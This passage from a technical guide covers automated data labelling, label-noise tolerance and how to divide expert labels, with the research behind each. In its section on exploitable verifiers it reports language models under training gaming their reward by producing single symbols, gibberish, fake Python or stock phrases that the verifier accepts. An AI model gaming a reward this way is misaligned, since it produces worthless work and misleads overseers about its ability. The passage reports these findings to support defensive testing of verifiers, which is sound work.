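In *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning*, Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues (2019) tested how far a few hours of rule-writing could replace hand labels in four medical tasks: detecting abnormal chest X-rays, abnormal knee X-rays, bleeding in head CT scans and seizure onset in recordings of brain activity. For the head scans, a radiology fellow wrote seven rules for labelling scans from their text reports, with several hours of help from a computer science student. Clinicians also labelled 170 scans by hand, and they compared these labels with the label model's output and revised the rules until further changes brought little improvement. The team then used the rules to label 4,000 scans and trained an image model on the scans and those labels, without the reports.

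The procedure took fewer than eight hours of clinicians' time per task, less than a tenth of the time that the worked example on costs allowed for writing rules. On average, the resulting models came within 3.75 AUC points (on a scale of 100) of models trained on full sets of hand labels, which the researchers describe as years of physicians' work. They scored 8.50 points higher than models trained on a tenth of those labels.

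The saving depends on having the reports. A radiologist had already interpreted every scan and written down the result, so the rules only had to extract a judgement that the hospital had already paid for. A team with only images would have to write rules about pixels, which is much harder. The eight hours exclude the student's time.

Language models can now write many of the rules. Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, describe EXPONA, a system that needs a description of the task, the list of possible labels and a small labelled seed set, usually about 1.5% of the data. It builds three kinds of labelling function:

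- GPT-4.1 writes short programs that look for telling words or phrases.
- Simple classifiers learn from word frequencies in random parts of the seed set.
- Other small classifiers learn from embeddings, the numerical representations of meaning that a pretrained language model produces.

Each classifier abstains unless its confidence passes a threshold, which EXPONA sets to favour precision over coverage. EXPONA then estimates each function's accuracy on the seed set and drops any function that scores below 90% of the best accuracy in its group. Next, it applies a looser cutoff across all the groups. A label model, Snorkel by default, combines the votes of the remaining functions.

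EXPONA includes classifiers because keyword rules miss meaning that no single word carries. Lam and colleagues give the example of a Yelp review complaining that a restaurant had closed to the public while its website and storefront still gave opening hours. An older system's rules abstained because they looked for phrases like "rude staff" and "highly recommend", but EXPONA's classifiers marked the review as negative. However, EXPONA made a similar mistake with finance comments, for which it had only 87 labelled examples. It labelled a comment thanking two rising stocks as neutral, because most of its functions abstained or voted neutral.

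Across eleven text-classification datasets, EXPONA's labels were better than those of three earlier systems for generating rules. The gain over a much simpler method, training a small neural network directly on the seed set, was often small. For classifying medical papers, the network scored 0.806 whether it was trained on the seed set or on EXPONA's labels, by an F1 that weights each class by its size. For film reviews, it scored 0.724 with the seed set and 0.738 with EXPONA's labels. The gap was large for YouTube comments (0.713 against 0.870), where the seed set had only 18 items. The baselines did not include having a language model label each text directly, which can cost a tenth of a cent per label for short texts.

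EXPONA also gives results for real rules that are likely to share mistakes, because its classifiers learn from overlapping parts of one seed set. On a dataset with 18 kinds of user request, models trained on majority-vote labels scored 0.618, and models trained on labels from FlyingSquid, the software that implements Fu and colleagues' equations, scored 0.490. The two methods were level on film reviews. Snorkel beat majority vote on comments about finance, 0.602 to 0.561, but lost narrowly on the other two datasets. On the user requests, label quality peaked at 20 functions per group and fell at 40.

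A team using such a system should therefore try majority vote first. It should also treat the seed set as tuning data, because EXPONA uses the same items to train its classifiers, set their thresholds and filter them.

### A term list followed by a classifier

The methods so far run every rule on every item. O'Brien and colleagues' filter marks each document "keep" or "remove". It instead uses a rule that needs little compute to choose which documents get a more compute-intensive check.

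A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, built the term list from 15,231 research papers that experts had classed as relevant. It first extracted scientific terms unlikely to appear in ordinary text. In a second pass, it kept only the terms it judged relevant to biological risk on their own. The researchers then removed any term for which fewer than 40% of the papers containing it were relevant.

Some terms on the final list are specific, such as the names of particular viruses. Others, such as "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells", are used throughout biology. For example, a farming page that is only about vaccinating chickens would go to the classifier if it mentioned two listed terms, "Newcastle disease virus" and "inactivated vaccine".

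About 92% of pretraining documents contained fewer than two listed terms, and the filter kept them without further checks. The other 8% can go to the classifier, a small fine-tuned language model that scores long documents chunk by chunk. Because the classifier runs on so few documents, the whole pipeline, including the compute needed to build it, would have added only 0.83% to the training compute.

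In the main experiments, the researchers used the classifier only in the last part of training, on a mix of web pages, scientific papers and instructions. The list flagged 9.36% of these documents, and the classifier kept nearly half of the flagged ones, so the filter removed 4.96% of the total. In the earlier and much larger part of training, they removed everything the list flagged.

A document that the list misses never reaches the classifier, so the two stages together can't have higher recall than the list alone. If the list catches 98% of relevant documents and the classifier catches 95% of those, the pipeline catches 93%. The list's recall is therefore the most important number to get right, and the published figure of 98% is less reliable than it looks.

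Most of the relevant documents in the test set were research papers, or versions of those papers that a language model had rewritten as articles, lectures or exams. The other 1,027 were web pages that Llama had labelled relevant. The researchers drew these only from pages the list had already flagged, so the list was certain to find all of them. Including the web pages raised its recall from 98.0% to 98.2%.

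The precision of 44% accounts for real mistakes on web pages, but the recall does not account for relevant web pages that the list missed. These pages are likely to use everyday language, since every term came from a research paper. To estimate how many were missed, someone qualified would need to judge a random sample of documents with fewer than two listed terms.

### Written criteria that a language model judges

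Keyword rules work badly for judgements about tone or helpfulness. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used a language model to apply written rules to such judgements in its work on chatbot safety. The input is a user's request and the chatbot's answer, and the output is a number used as a reward in reinforcement learning.

The researchers broke the desired behaviour into propositions that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "states that it can't comply" and "criticises the user". A language model, the grader, sees one proposition at a time with a few examples and answers yes or no. The researchers used the probability that the grader gave to "yes" as a feature. They preferred narrow questions because they had found language models more accurate on those than on rating an answer against a long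 policy all at once.

A linear formula turns the features into a reward:

total reward = R + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N.

R is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only for helpfulness, each φ is a feature, and each w is its weight. Five of the features summarise the overall quality of the answer and the rest are propositions, for a total of 18 to 23 features depending on whether the chatbot should comply, refuse briefly or refuse with sympathy.

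This example applies the formula to a request that the chatbot should refuse, using three propositions with invented weights: +1 for an apology, +2 for a refusal and −2 for criticising the user. Answer X is a polite refusal, and answer Y refuses with a lecture.

| | Reward model | Apology | Refusal | Criticism | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 3.35 |
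| Answer Y | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.14 |

The reward model alone prefers Y, and the total reward prefers X. Real weights come from fitting. For each request, a language model wrote four answers of known rank: an ideal one, two with flaws and one that was unacceptable. The fitting procedure then looked for weights that minimise the average of

max(0, 1 + reward of the worse answer − reward of the better answer)

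over all pairs. A pair costs nothing once the better answer leads by at least 1. Here the lead is 2.21, so this pair would no longer affect the weights. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

Researchers labelled 518 answers by hand, marking every relevant proposition true or false, and rewrote the grader's prompts until it did well on those answers. If the policy changes, they can edit a prompt to apply the new rule to all answers at once, whereas human ratings may have to be collected again.

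Larger graders were much more accurate. The smallest of four models averaged 44% across the propositions, which is worse than chance on yes-or-no questions. The next two averaged 68% and 75%, and the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4, averaged 94%. The smallest model was right only 3% of the time about whether an answer contained threatening language, as would happen if it nearly always answered "yes" and hardly any answers were threatening. The largest model's accuracy ranged from 83% on whether an answer fully complied with the request to almost 100% on threats.

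Mu and colleagues measured these accuracies on the same hand-labelled set they had used to tune the prompts, so the 94% is probably somewhat too high for new answers. Accuracy on individual rules can also be lower than the average. If a grader is wrong 17% of the time about full compliance, that error enters the reward each time the formula uses the proposition.

### Final answers and continued solutions in mathematics

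Mathematics problems often have a known answer, which allows a much simpler labeller. An answer-matching verifier finds the final answer in a model's solution, converts it and the answer key to a common form, and compares them. The model is usually required to put its answer in a set place or format so that the verifier can find it. The conversion is needed because 0.5, 1/2 and 50% may all be correct. Numerical answers usually get a small tolerance for rounding, and a computer algebra program can check whether two formulas are equal.

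Most of such a verifier's mistakes are correct answers that it rejects because the model put the answer in the wrong place or used a form that the program couldn't convert. This fits Gupta and Joshi's survey, where rule-based checkers for mathematics had very high precision and lower recall. The verifier also doesn't check the reasoning, so it rewards a solution whose errors cancel out.

Matching gives one label for the whole solution. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, extended it to label every step without human graders. They used the sampled completions described under costs: a language model, the completer, continues the solution several times from a given step, and an answer-matching check marks each continuation. Wang and colleagues define two labels for the step. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise. The soft label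 is the share that do:

soft label = continuations with the right answer / all continuations.

If three of eight continuations succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375.

Both labels measure how promising a step is for that particular completer, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct. A sound first step in a very hard problem may get a low soft label because the completer fails later on. The hard label can instead mark a wrong step as correct. Suppose the completer still reaches the right answer from a wrong step one time in ten, either because it corrects the error or by chance. With four independent continuations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. With eight it is 57%, so running more continuations produces more false positives.

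Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were right for 86% of the steps at four continuations and became less accurate as the team added more, while the soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones. Models trained on either kind of label still performed about equally well, and the team used hard labels because they were simpler to train on.

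The 86% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 91%, and it does not apply to the labels used for training. The team made those labels, for about 440,000 solutions, using a completer with 7 billion parameters and eight continuations per step. Both changes probably made the labels worse, since Wang and colleagues found that larger completers gave better labels and that using more than four continuations made hard labels less accurate.

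## Setting how much label error the training can tolerate

A team should decide how much label error it can accept before it audits the labels, because almost any error rate can seem acceptable once the audit is paid for. Random errors mostly increase the number of labels that training needs, and a short calculation gives the increase. Systematic errors need a separate limit, because extra labels from the same pipeline repeat them.

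### Random errors in two classes

Suppose every page is either on topic or off topic, and every label has the same chance, η (eta), of naming the wrong class. Training in effect picks, from many possible classifiers, one that agrees well with the labels. A classifier disagrees with a label when exactly one of them is wrong, so a classifier with a true error rate of e disagrees with this share of the labels:

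e × (1 − η) + (1 − e) × η = η + (1 − 2η) × e.

If one classifier is wrong on 5% of pages and another on 10%, their error rates measured against perfect labels differ by 5 points. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the classifiers disagree with 23% and 26% of them, so the gap shrinks to 3 points. This is 1 − 2η = 0.6 times its original size, where η is the fraction of labels that are wrong. The random variation in the gap hardly changes, because it depends on how many pages the two classifiers label differently, which the label errors don't affect. That variation shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the team needs 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many labels to distinguish the smaller gap from chance equally well.

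In general, the number of labels must grow by a factor of

1 / (1 − 2η)²,

which is 1.6 at a 10% error rate, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. At 50% the labels carry no information. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives the same factor in a standard bound by Angluin on how many labels a learning algorithm needs. It also considers collecting several independent labels for each item and taking the majority. That needs slightly more labels in total, so a team with plenty of unlabelled items does better to label new ones.

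By the same formula, N noisy labels are worth about N × (1 − 2η)² perfect ones. This gives an estimate of the damage per error, which was missing from the earlier cost example. There, a pipeline saved $487,000 on 100,000 items and would break even at about $49 of damage per error. If 10% of its labels are wrong, the 100,000 labels are worth 64,000 perfect ones. Buying the missing 36,000 from experts at $5 each would cost $180,000, or $18 per error. If the team has another 56,000 items to label automatically, it can make up the shortfall at almost no cost.

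A team that knows how many perfect labels would be enough, n, can solve for the highest tolerable error rate:

η = (1 − √(n / N)) / 2.

If 30,000 perfect labels would be enough and the pipeline can label 100,000 items, the highest tolerable error rate η is 23%. With a million items it is 41%. In practice the team has only an estimate of η. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives the algorithm an upper bound on the error rate and calculates the sample size from that bound. This is safe because the required sample size grows with the error rate, so the bound can only lead to more labels than necessary. The upper end of an audit's confidence interval can serve as this bound.

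All this assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every item, and that the model doesn't simply memorise the labels. Real errors tend to gather on the hard items, where they can do less harm. Suppose that, among pages the model has no way to tell apart, 60% are on topic. A labeller that gives each of these pages a 60% chance of being marked on topic will often be wrong about individual pages, but a model trained on its labels still learns the right proportion. Ahfock and McLachlan (2021), in *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification*, show that labels drawn this way hold as much statistical information as the true ones.

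### Unequal rates of false positives and false negatives

Few automatic labellers make both mistakes at the same rate. Write a for the false positive rate and b for the false negative rate, the share of on-topic pages that the labeller misses. In a group of pages of which a share q is truly on topic, the labeller flags the share

q′ = a + J × q, where J = 1 − a − b.

A model learns from differences in q between groups of pages, and in the labels those differences are only J times their true size. The variance of a flagged share measured on n pages is q′(1 − q′) / n. The number of labels needed therefore grows by a factor of

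q′(1 − q′) / (J² × q(1 − q)).

If both error rates are η and half of the pages are on topic, this is 1/(1 − 2η)² again. For rare classes, the two kinds of error have very different costs:

| Share of pages truly on topic | Labels needed if the labeller only misses 10% of on-topic pages | Labels needed if the labeller only flags 10% of off-topic pages |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 times as many | 1.2 times as many |
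| 10% | 1.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 1% | 1.1 times | 12 times |

In the bottom row, 10 of the 1,000 pages are on topic. A 10% false negative rate misses one of them, while a 10% false positive rate mixes all 10 with 99 wrongly flagged pages.

One-sided errors also shift the model's boundary between the classes. If 70% of one kind of page is on topic and the labeller misses 40% of on-topic pages, only 42% of that kind are flagged, so a model that predicts the more common label will classify the whole kind as off topic. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) gives conditions under which the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones, and these limit how much noise any one kind of item can have. If the errors are random within each class, the team can correct the shift by choosing the model's threshold on the tuning set.

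### More than two classes

With ten classes, training labels can be useful even when most of them are wrong. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues tested this in *Who Said What* (2017) on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Before training, they changed each label, with a set probability, to one of the nine wrong digits. Each image then kept the same label throughout training, so the network could not average out the errors over repeated passes. The network misread 1.01% of the test digits when trained on perfect labels, 2.29% with half the labels wrong, and 8.23% with 80% wrong. Even at 80%, the right digit is the most common label. For example, 20% of the sevens are labelled 7, and about 9% are labelled as each of the other digits.

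Guan and colleagues estimated what such labels are worth from their mutual information with the truth, which measures how much a label reveals about the right answer. For K equally common classes, with the wrong labels spread evenly, it is

information = ln K + (1 − η) × ln(1 − η) + η × ln(η / (K − 1)).

A perfect label for one of ten digits carries ln 10, or about 2.3, nats of information. A label that is right 20% of the time carries 0.044 nats, so 60,000 such labels carry as much information as 60,000 × 0.044 / 2.3, or about 1,148, clean ones. In practice, training on about 1,000 clean labels gave similar results.

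The same calculation works for two classes and gives somewhat higher requirements than the formula derived above:

| Wrong labels | Two classes, 1/(1 − 2η)² | Two classes, by information | Ten classes, by information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times as many | 1.9 times | 1.3 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 3.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 8.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 40% | 25 times | 34 times | 3.1 times |
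| 50% | No number is enough | No number is enough | 4.5 times |

A small mistake about η changes the result at least as much as switching between the two methods does. If η were 33% instead of 30%, the first formula would give 8.7 instead of 6.3.

Also in 2017, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues went further in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, adding up to 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. At that highest level, a network still classified over 90% of the MNIST test digits correctly, although only about 11 in every 101 training labels were correct, and about 10 would be if all the labels were random. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy stayed above 85% with ten random labels per clean one.

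These networks were small by today's standards. The experiments also measured how much more data the networks needed when labels were noisy. To reach 90% on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. Counting the random labels, the total rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. The information formula predicts a factor of 19.

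Rolnick and colleagues also skewed the wrong labels towards particular digits, which did little harm until the most common wrong digit was almost as common as the right one. The errors did not depend on the image, as an automatic labeller's usually do, so every seven had the same chance of a wrong label however it was written.

### Why systematic errors need a separate limit

A pipeline that gets 5% of its labels wrong can be nearly harmless or can teach the model a mistake, depending on where the errors fall:

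| Where the errors fall | Error rate there | Labels needed there |
|---|---|---|
| On all pages alike | 5% | 1.2 times as many |
| On one page in five, such as news stories | 25% | 4 times |
| On one page in 20, such as guides to removing computer viruses | 100% | No number is enough |

The model can usually distinguish a news story from a virus-removal guide, so it learns an answer for each. In a group where most labels are wrong, the factor 1 − 2η is negative, so a classifier that gives the wrong answer matches the labels better than one that gives the right answer. Adding more of these labels makes training more certain to produce the wrong classifier. Testing the model on labels from the same pipeline won't reveal the problem, because the model will score well on labels that contain the same mistake.

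An error is systematic in this sense only if it follows something that the trained model can detect. For example, the rule-based labeller for X-ray reports marks a finding as present when a radiologist denies it in words that the rules don't cover. These errors depend on the wording of the reports, but the image model trains on the X-rays without the reports. The errors are therefore close to random for that model, unless the radiologists who favour that wording also tend to see a particular kind of patient or use a particular machine.

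### Random errors in rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes the answers that the verifier marks, so it can learn to write more of the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. To keep the theory simple, we assume for now that the verifier's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is right.

Training favours answers with above-average rewards. On average a right answer earns 1 − b and a wrong one earns a, so right answers lead by J = 1 − a − b. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how this lead affects learning. If p is the share of wrong answers, it changes at the speed

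−(learning rate) × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so wrong answers die out if J is above zero, take over if it is below zero, and drift if it is zero. As long as J is positive, errors in this model change only how fast training gets to the right answers. False negatives matter most near the end. Without them, the share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t², where t is training time, and with any at all it falls only as 1/t.

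On the 500 mathematics problems from the first section, the rule-based checker had a J of 0.90 and the language model had a J of 0.50. By this theory, labels from either could train a model, but training would take longer with the language model's labels.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python while corrupting its rewards at random. Its score on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. However, training lasted only two passes through the data, so slower learning also meant a lower final score. Gupta and Joshi report the scores at J = 0.3 as 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

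Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a larger set of experiments, mainly with Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and unit tests scored them. With probability η, the researchers inverted the test results for the whole group of 16. This reverses the training signal exactly, so the average signal is 1 − 2η times the clean one. Clean training gave a score of 0.890 on 90 other problems. With up to 20% of the groups inverted, the score was within one percentage point of that, but the interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so the true loss could be larger. At 30% the score was two points below the clean one. The best score during training was 8 points below the clean one at 40% and 30 points below at 50%.

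Inverting whole groups is a mild form of error because it either preserves or reverses all the comparisons within a group. When the researchers instead inverted the results of individual programs at a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 for training without inverted results. The 0.864 comes from only two runs.

The paper also has a grid of 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, each from 5% to 50%. The best score was 0.892 with both at 5% and 0.781 with both at 50%. It was 0.896 with 5% false positives and 50% false negatives, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. As Plesner and colleagues explain, the design can't test whether false positives do more damage than false negatives. For each group of 16 programs, one random draw decided whether to reject everything that passed, and another decided whether to accept everything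 that failed. If only one of these happens, all 16 programs get the same reward and the model learns nothing about correctness from that group. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the training signal essentially the same. The difference between 0.896 and 0.878 is probably chance, and nearly every cell in the grid is a single run.

These experiments also redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so the model never trained on errors that persisted. Other models may tolerate less error. In results that Gupta and Joshi collected, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of questions inverted, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

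### Verifiers that reject right answers

Verifiers that match answers by rule err mostly by rejecting correct answers (false negatives). In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model answer about 250,000 mathematics problems four times each and collected the 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based verifier rejected. Two other language models both judged 38.5% of these answers to be correct. The researchers checked 200 of that group by hand and agreed that 199 were correct. The most common cause of the false rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and notation.

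The 38.5% is a share of the rejections, so it is not the false negative rate. With about a million answers in total, the verifier probably rejected roughly 10% of the right ones. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the count leaves out right answers that either language model misjudged.

Xu and colleagues also tracked wrongly rejected answers during training. The share of questions with at least one rose to 46.7% for one model and 50.5% for another. This is a running total, which can never fall, so the rise alone is weak evidence that the verifier got worse. About 20% of the answers at each step were false negatives, which is a more useful figure. Early on, the verifier marked every answer wrong for 50% of the questions, while the language models did so for only 35%. The 15% of questions on which they differed taught the model nothing, because all their answers got the same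 reward.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based verifiers against GPT-4o's judgements, after checking 1,000 of those judgements against two people's. Precision was almost perfect throughout. Recall on mathematics ranged from 0.95 on easy collections to 0.78 on a hard one, and was lower for stronger models' answers. On questions from across the sciences, the verifiers' recall was only 0.35, 0.47 and 0.58.

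The researchers then tried a hybrid verifier, in which a small language model rechecks each answer that the rules reject. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3, but training took 25.7% longer. On the science questions, where the rules had a recall of 0.47, a hybrid verifier raised the score on a hard science test from 41.4 to 45.0. False negatives therefore lowered scores by a few points, even though in theory training still moves the model in the right direction.

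### Verifiers that the model can exploit

In the same experiments, training failed with one of the more accurate verifiers. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to check answers, which raised its recall on the answers that rules reject from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. After about 450 training steps with this verifier, the rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's marks for the model being trained fell. That model had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening curly bracket, or with long stretches of gibberish, and the verifier accepted both. Its final score on the science questions was 35.9, slightly below its score before training.

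The researchers then tested a range of verifiers on 13 kinds of nonsense answer. Verifiers that reason in writing before giving a verdict often accepted them, and one accepted 77.9% of the answers of one kind. xVerify, which gives only a verdict, accepted almost none, and a training run with it showed no exploitation. The untuned version of the exploited verifier also failed many of these tests but had caused no trouble in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to find the loopholes, so one run without exploitation is weak evidence that the same verifier would be safe for training a stronger model.

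Egashira and colleagues deliberately added errors of this kind to a verifier that checked long sums with decimals. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write pretend Python code followed by a made-up result. It ended up getting 0.6% of the sums right, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of an otherwise normal solution, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

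The result of training depended mostly on how often the model already produced the error pattern at the start and whether answers with the pattern tended to be right. The starting error rate did not determine the outcome. One verifier accepted any answer close enough to the true sum, and training with it levelled off. A verifier limited to the half of that range above or below the true sum accepted fewer wrong answers but gave worse results, probably because its errors pushed the model in one direction. Systematic false negatives were much less harmful. When the verifier rejected everything written in English, one of the models learned to answer in Chinese and then improved.

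These were artificial patterns in simple arithmetic, but Gupta and Joshi found similar results with real verifiers in their survey of 58 studies. With one language model as the judge, 94% of the answers in training turned into the words "Thought Process:". They conclude that the kind of error determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, and the error rate determines how severe the effect is within each kind.

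In the survey, errors that the model can't exploit did less harm. Weak unit tests that passed faulty programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points and hardly changed the score on new problems. Answer keys that contained the model's own typical mistakes lowered the score by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. This evidence is strong only for a narrow range of systems, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics.

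### A procedure for setting the limits

The following steps give separate limits for false positives, false negatives and systematic errors. The numbers are starting points, and a team should change them to suit its own costs.

1. **Decide how the labels will be used.** The calculations above apply when a model learns from the labels and can average out their errors. A pretraining filter uses its labels directly, so every document it misses stays in the data. If 1% of 410 million documents are on topic, a filter with 98% recall leaves 82,000 of them in. The limit on false negatives then depends on how much harm those documents could do, and the limit on false positives depends on how much useful text the team is willing to lose.

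2. **Estimate how many perfect labels would be enough.** Results on a similar task can give a rough figure. Otherwise the team can train on growing parts of its tuning set and see how quickly the score levels off. Suppose the answer is 30,000 and the pipeline can label 100,000 items. The team can then afford errors that raise the number of labels needed by a factor of up to 3.3.

3. **Split that allowance using the true prevalence.** If the pipeline misses 10% of on-topic pages, the formula with J allows it to flag up to about 14% of off-topic pages when one page in ten is on topic. When one page in a hundred is on topic, the limit is about 1.7%. It makes sense to set the limits well inside these figures, because some of the errors will not be random.

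4. **For a verifier, set a minimum J and a lower limit on false positives than on false negatives.** Gupta and Joshi note that the literature gives conflicting advice about whether to put precision first or to maximise J. A limit on each rate avoids having to choose. A J of at least 0.7, with at most 5% false positives, leaves room for 25% false negatives. That minimum is also well above 0.4, the J at which Qwen3 8B lost two points and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed. Rules with a recall of 0.47 fail this test whatever their precision.

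5. **Limit the error rate within each kind of item.** The team should list the kinds of item that its rules or prompts could treat differently, such as news stories, scanned documents or answers with units. An error rate of 50% within a kind is the point at which the model starts to learn the wrong answer. A limit of 30% is safer, although even that means 6.3 times as many labels for that kind. Very small kinds may not matter to the finished model, and an audit of a few hundred items will contain too few of them to measure.

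6. **Allow no known exploit in a verifier.** Before training, the team should try blank answers, single symbols, gibberish, stock opening phrases and answers that merely assert that they are correct. Any pattern that reliably earns a reward for a wrong answer needs fixing, however rare it is in the audit sample, because training can make it common.

7. **Write the limits down before the audit, and compare them with the unfavourable end of each confidence interval.** If the limit on false positives is 5%, an estimate of 4% with an interval from 2% to 7% does not meet it. Verifiers need checking again as training goes on, because the answers they mark keep changing.

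## Dividing expert labels between checking and training

Once a team has set its limits on label error, it has to divide its expert labels between the audit sample, the tuning set and the training data. The audit comes first, because without it the team can't tell whether the pipeline meets the limits. Of the remaining labels, one used for tuning can improve thousands of automatic labels. For example, if it shows that a rule looking for "not" also matches "notable", a single fix removes that mistake everywhere. A label used for training teaches the model about one item, but nobody has to write a rule to use it.

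### The case for training on expert labels

Methods that train on rule-made labels usually also need some expert labels, which research papers call "clean" labels, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the clean labels would be more useful as training data, using eight English datasets with rule-made labels and tasks such as sorting news by topic and finding names in text. Five methods trained the language model RoBERTa on the rule-made labels and used the clean ones only for tuning. The study compared these with plain fine-tuning of RoBERTa on the clean labels alone. When all the available clean labels were used (from 178 to about 12,000 per dataset), plain fine-tuning did better in almost every case.

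With fewer than five clean labels per class, COSINE, one of the best methods for training on rule-made labels, did better than fine-tuning on the clean labels. With ten per class, fine-tuning was ahead on three of the four text-classification tasks. It needed 10 to 20 per class to get ahead on the two tasks that classify relations between things named in a sentence. For finding names, it needed 50 clean sentences on one dataset and 400 on the other. Those 400 were 0.3% of the number of rule-labelled sentences that COSINE trained on.

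The methods for rule-made labels also failed without clean labels. When the researchers chose the settings at random or with rule-made labels, the trained models were barely better than the rules themselves.

A team can also train a model first on all the rule-made labels and then on the clean ones. Zhu and colleagues found that this did about as well as more elaborate methods. But with 50 clean labels per class, or 500 labelled sentences for finding names, it improved on training with the clean labels alone by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

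The clean labels helped most in this sequence when they contradicted the rules. Performance dropped substantially when more than 70% of the clean labels agreed with the rule-made ones, and the best share was around half. If a pipeline is right 90% of the time, a random sample of 500 items contains only about 50 corrections. A sample with more of the pipeline's mistakes would be better for training, but it would overstate the error rate in an audit.

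### The crossover point

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the benchmark datasets were too easy and some of their rules were badly written. They measured the crossover point, the number of clean labels at which a model trained only on those labels matches the best model that also uses the rule-made labels. The crossover point was below 200 on four of six older datasets.

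The BoxWRENCH benchmark uses harder tasks. Banking77 sorts bank customers' questions into 77 kinds, and Amazon31 sorts product reviews into 31 categories. In both, the crossover point was above 1,000 clean labels. Claude9, which looks for unfair clauses in online terms of service, had only 200 clean labels, and the model trained on them never caught up.

This is how accuracy on Banking77 changed with the number of clean labels:

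| Clean labels | Clean labels only | Rule-made labels, then clean |
|---|---|---|
| About 60 | 24% | 57% |
| 125 | 38% | 67% |
| 250 | 57% | 75% |
| 500 | 75% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 87% |

Some of the dispute comes from counting labels in total rather than per class. With 77 classes, 1,000 labels is only 13 per class, close to the ten per class in *Weaker Than You Think*. The two papers also compare training on clean labels alone with different alternatives. Zhu and colleagues got their figure of ten by comparing it with models that used clean labels only for tuning, while Zhang and colleagues also let those models train on the clean labels. The choice of comparison changes the result on ChemProt, a dataset of ten kinds of relation between chemicals and proteins. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment with 50 clean labels per class, the model trained on clean labels alone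 scored 0.707, compared with 0.583 for training on rule-made labels and tuning on clean ones, and 0.737 for training on both kinds in sequence.

Class imbalance and specialist knowledge explain the result on Claude9. More than 90% of its sentences belong to one class, so a random 200 would include fewer than 20 from the other eight classes combined. A law graduate student wrote rules to detect those rare classes. When all 200 clean labels were used, the average F1 across the classes was 0.58 with the rules and 0.35 without them. Accuracy was 91% either way.

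Better rules also raise the crossover point. For ChemProt, the team consulted a doctoral student in neuroscience, removed inaccurate rules, stopped "not" from matching "notable", and added a check on the distance between the chemical and the protein in the text to some rules. The rules' precision rose from 0.55 to 0.63, and the crossover point for F1 from about 800 labels to 1,600.

The rules can help very little even when the crossover point is high. With 803 clean labels, the improved ChemProt rules raised accuracy only from 77.3% to 77.8%, which is within the variation between runs. On Amazon31, the gain was 2.5 percentage points at about 360 clean labels and 0.2 at 5,805. A team should therefore check the gap between the two curves at the number of labels it can afford.

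The table also leaves out the 250 clean examples that people used to write the Banking77 rules. If a team used 250 labels to write rules and another 250 for training, it would get 75% accuracy, the same as using all 500 for training. But it can also train on the first 250, which should bring accuracy close to the 82% in the table. Labels used to write rules can't serve as an audit sample, though.

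Experts could also spend the time they use for writing rules on labelling. In the worked example on costs, writing the rules took 80 hours, enough to label 1,600 items at three minutes each. Those rules are worth writing only if they help the model more than 1,600 extra clean labels would. The medical rules, which took clinicians under eight hours per task, had to help more than only about 160 extra labels would.

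### Buying a mixture of weak and good labels

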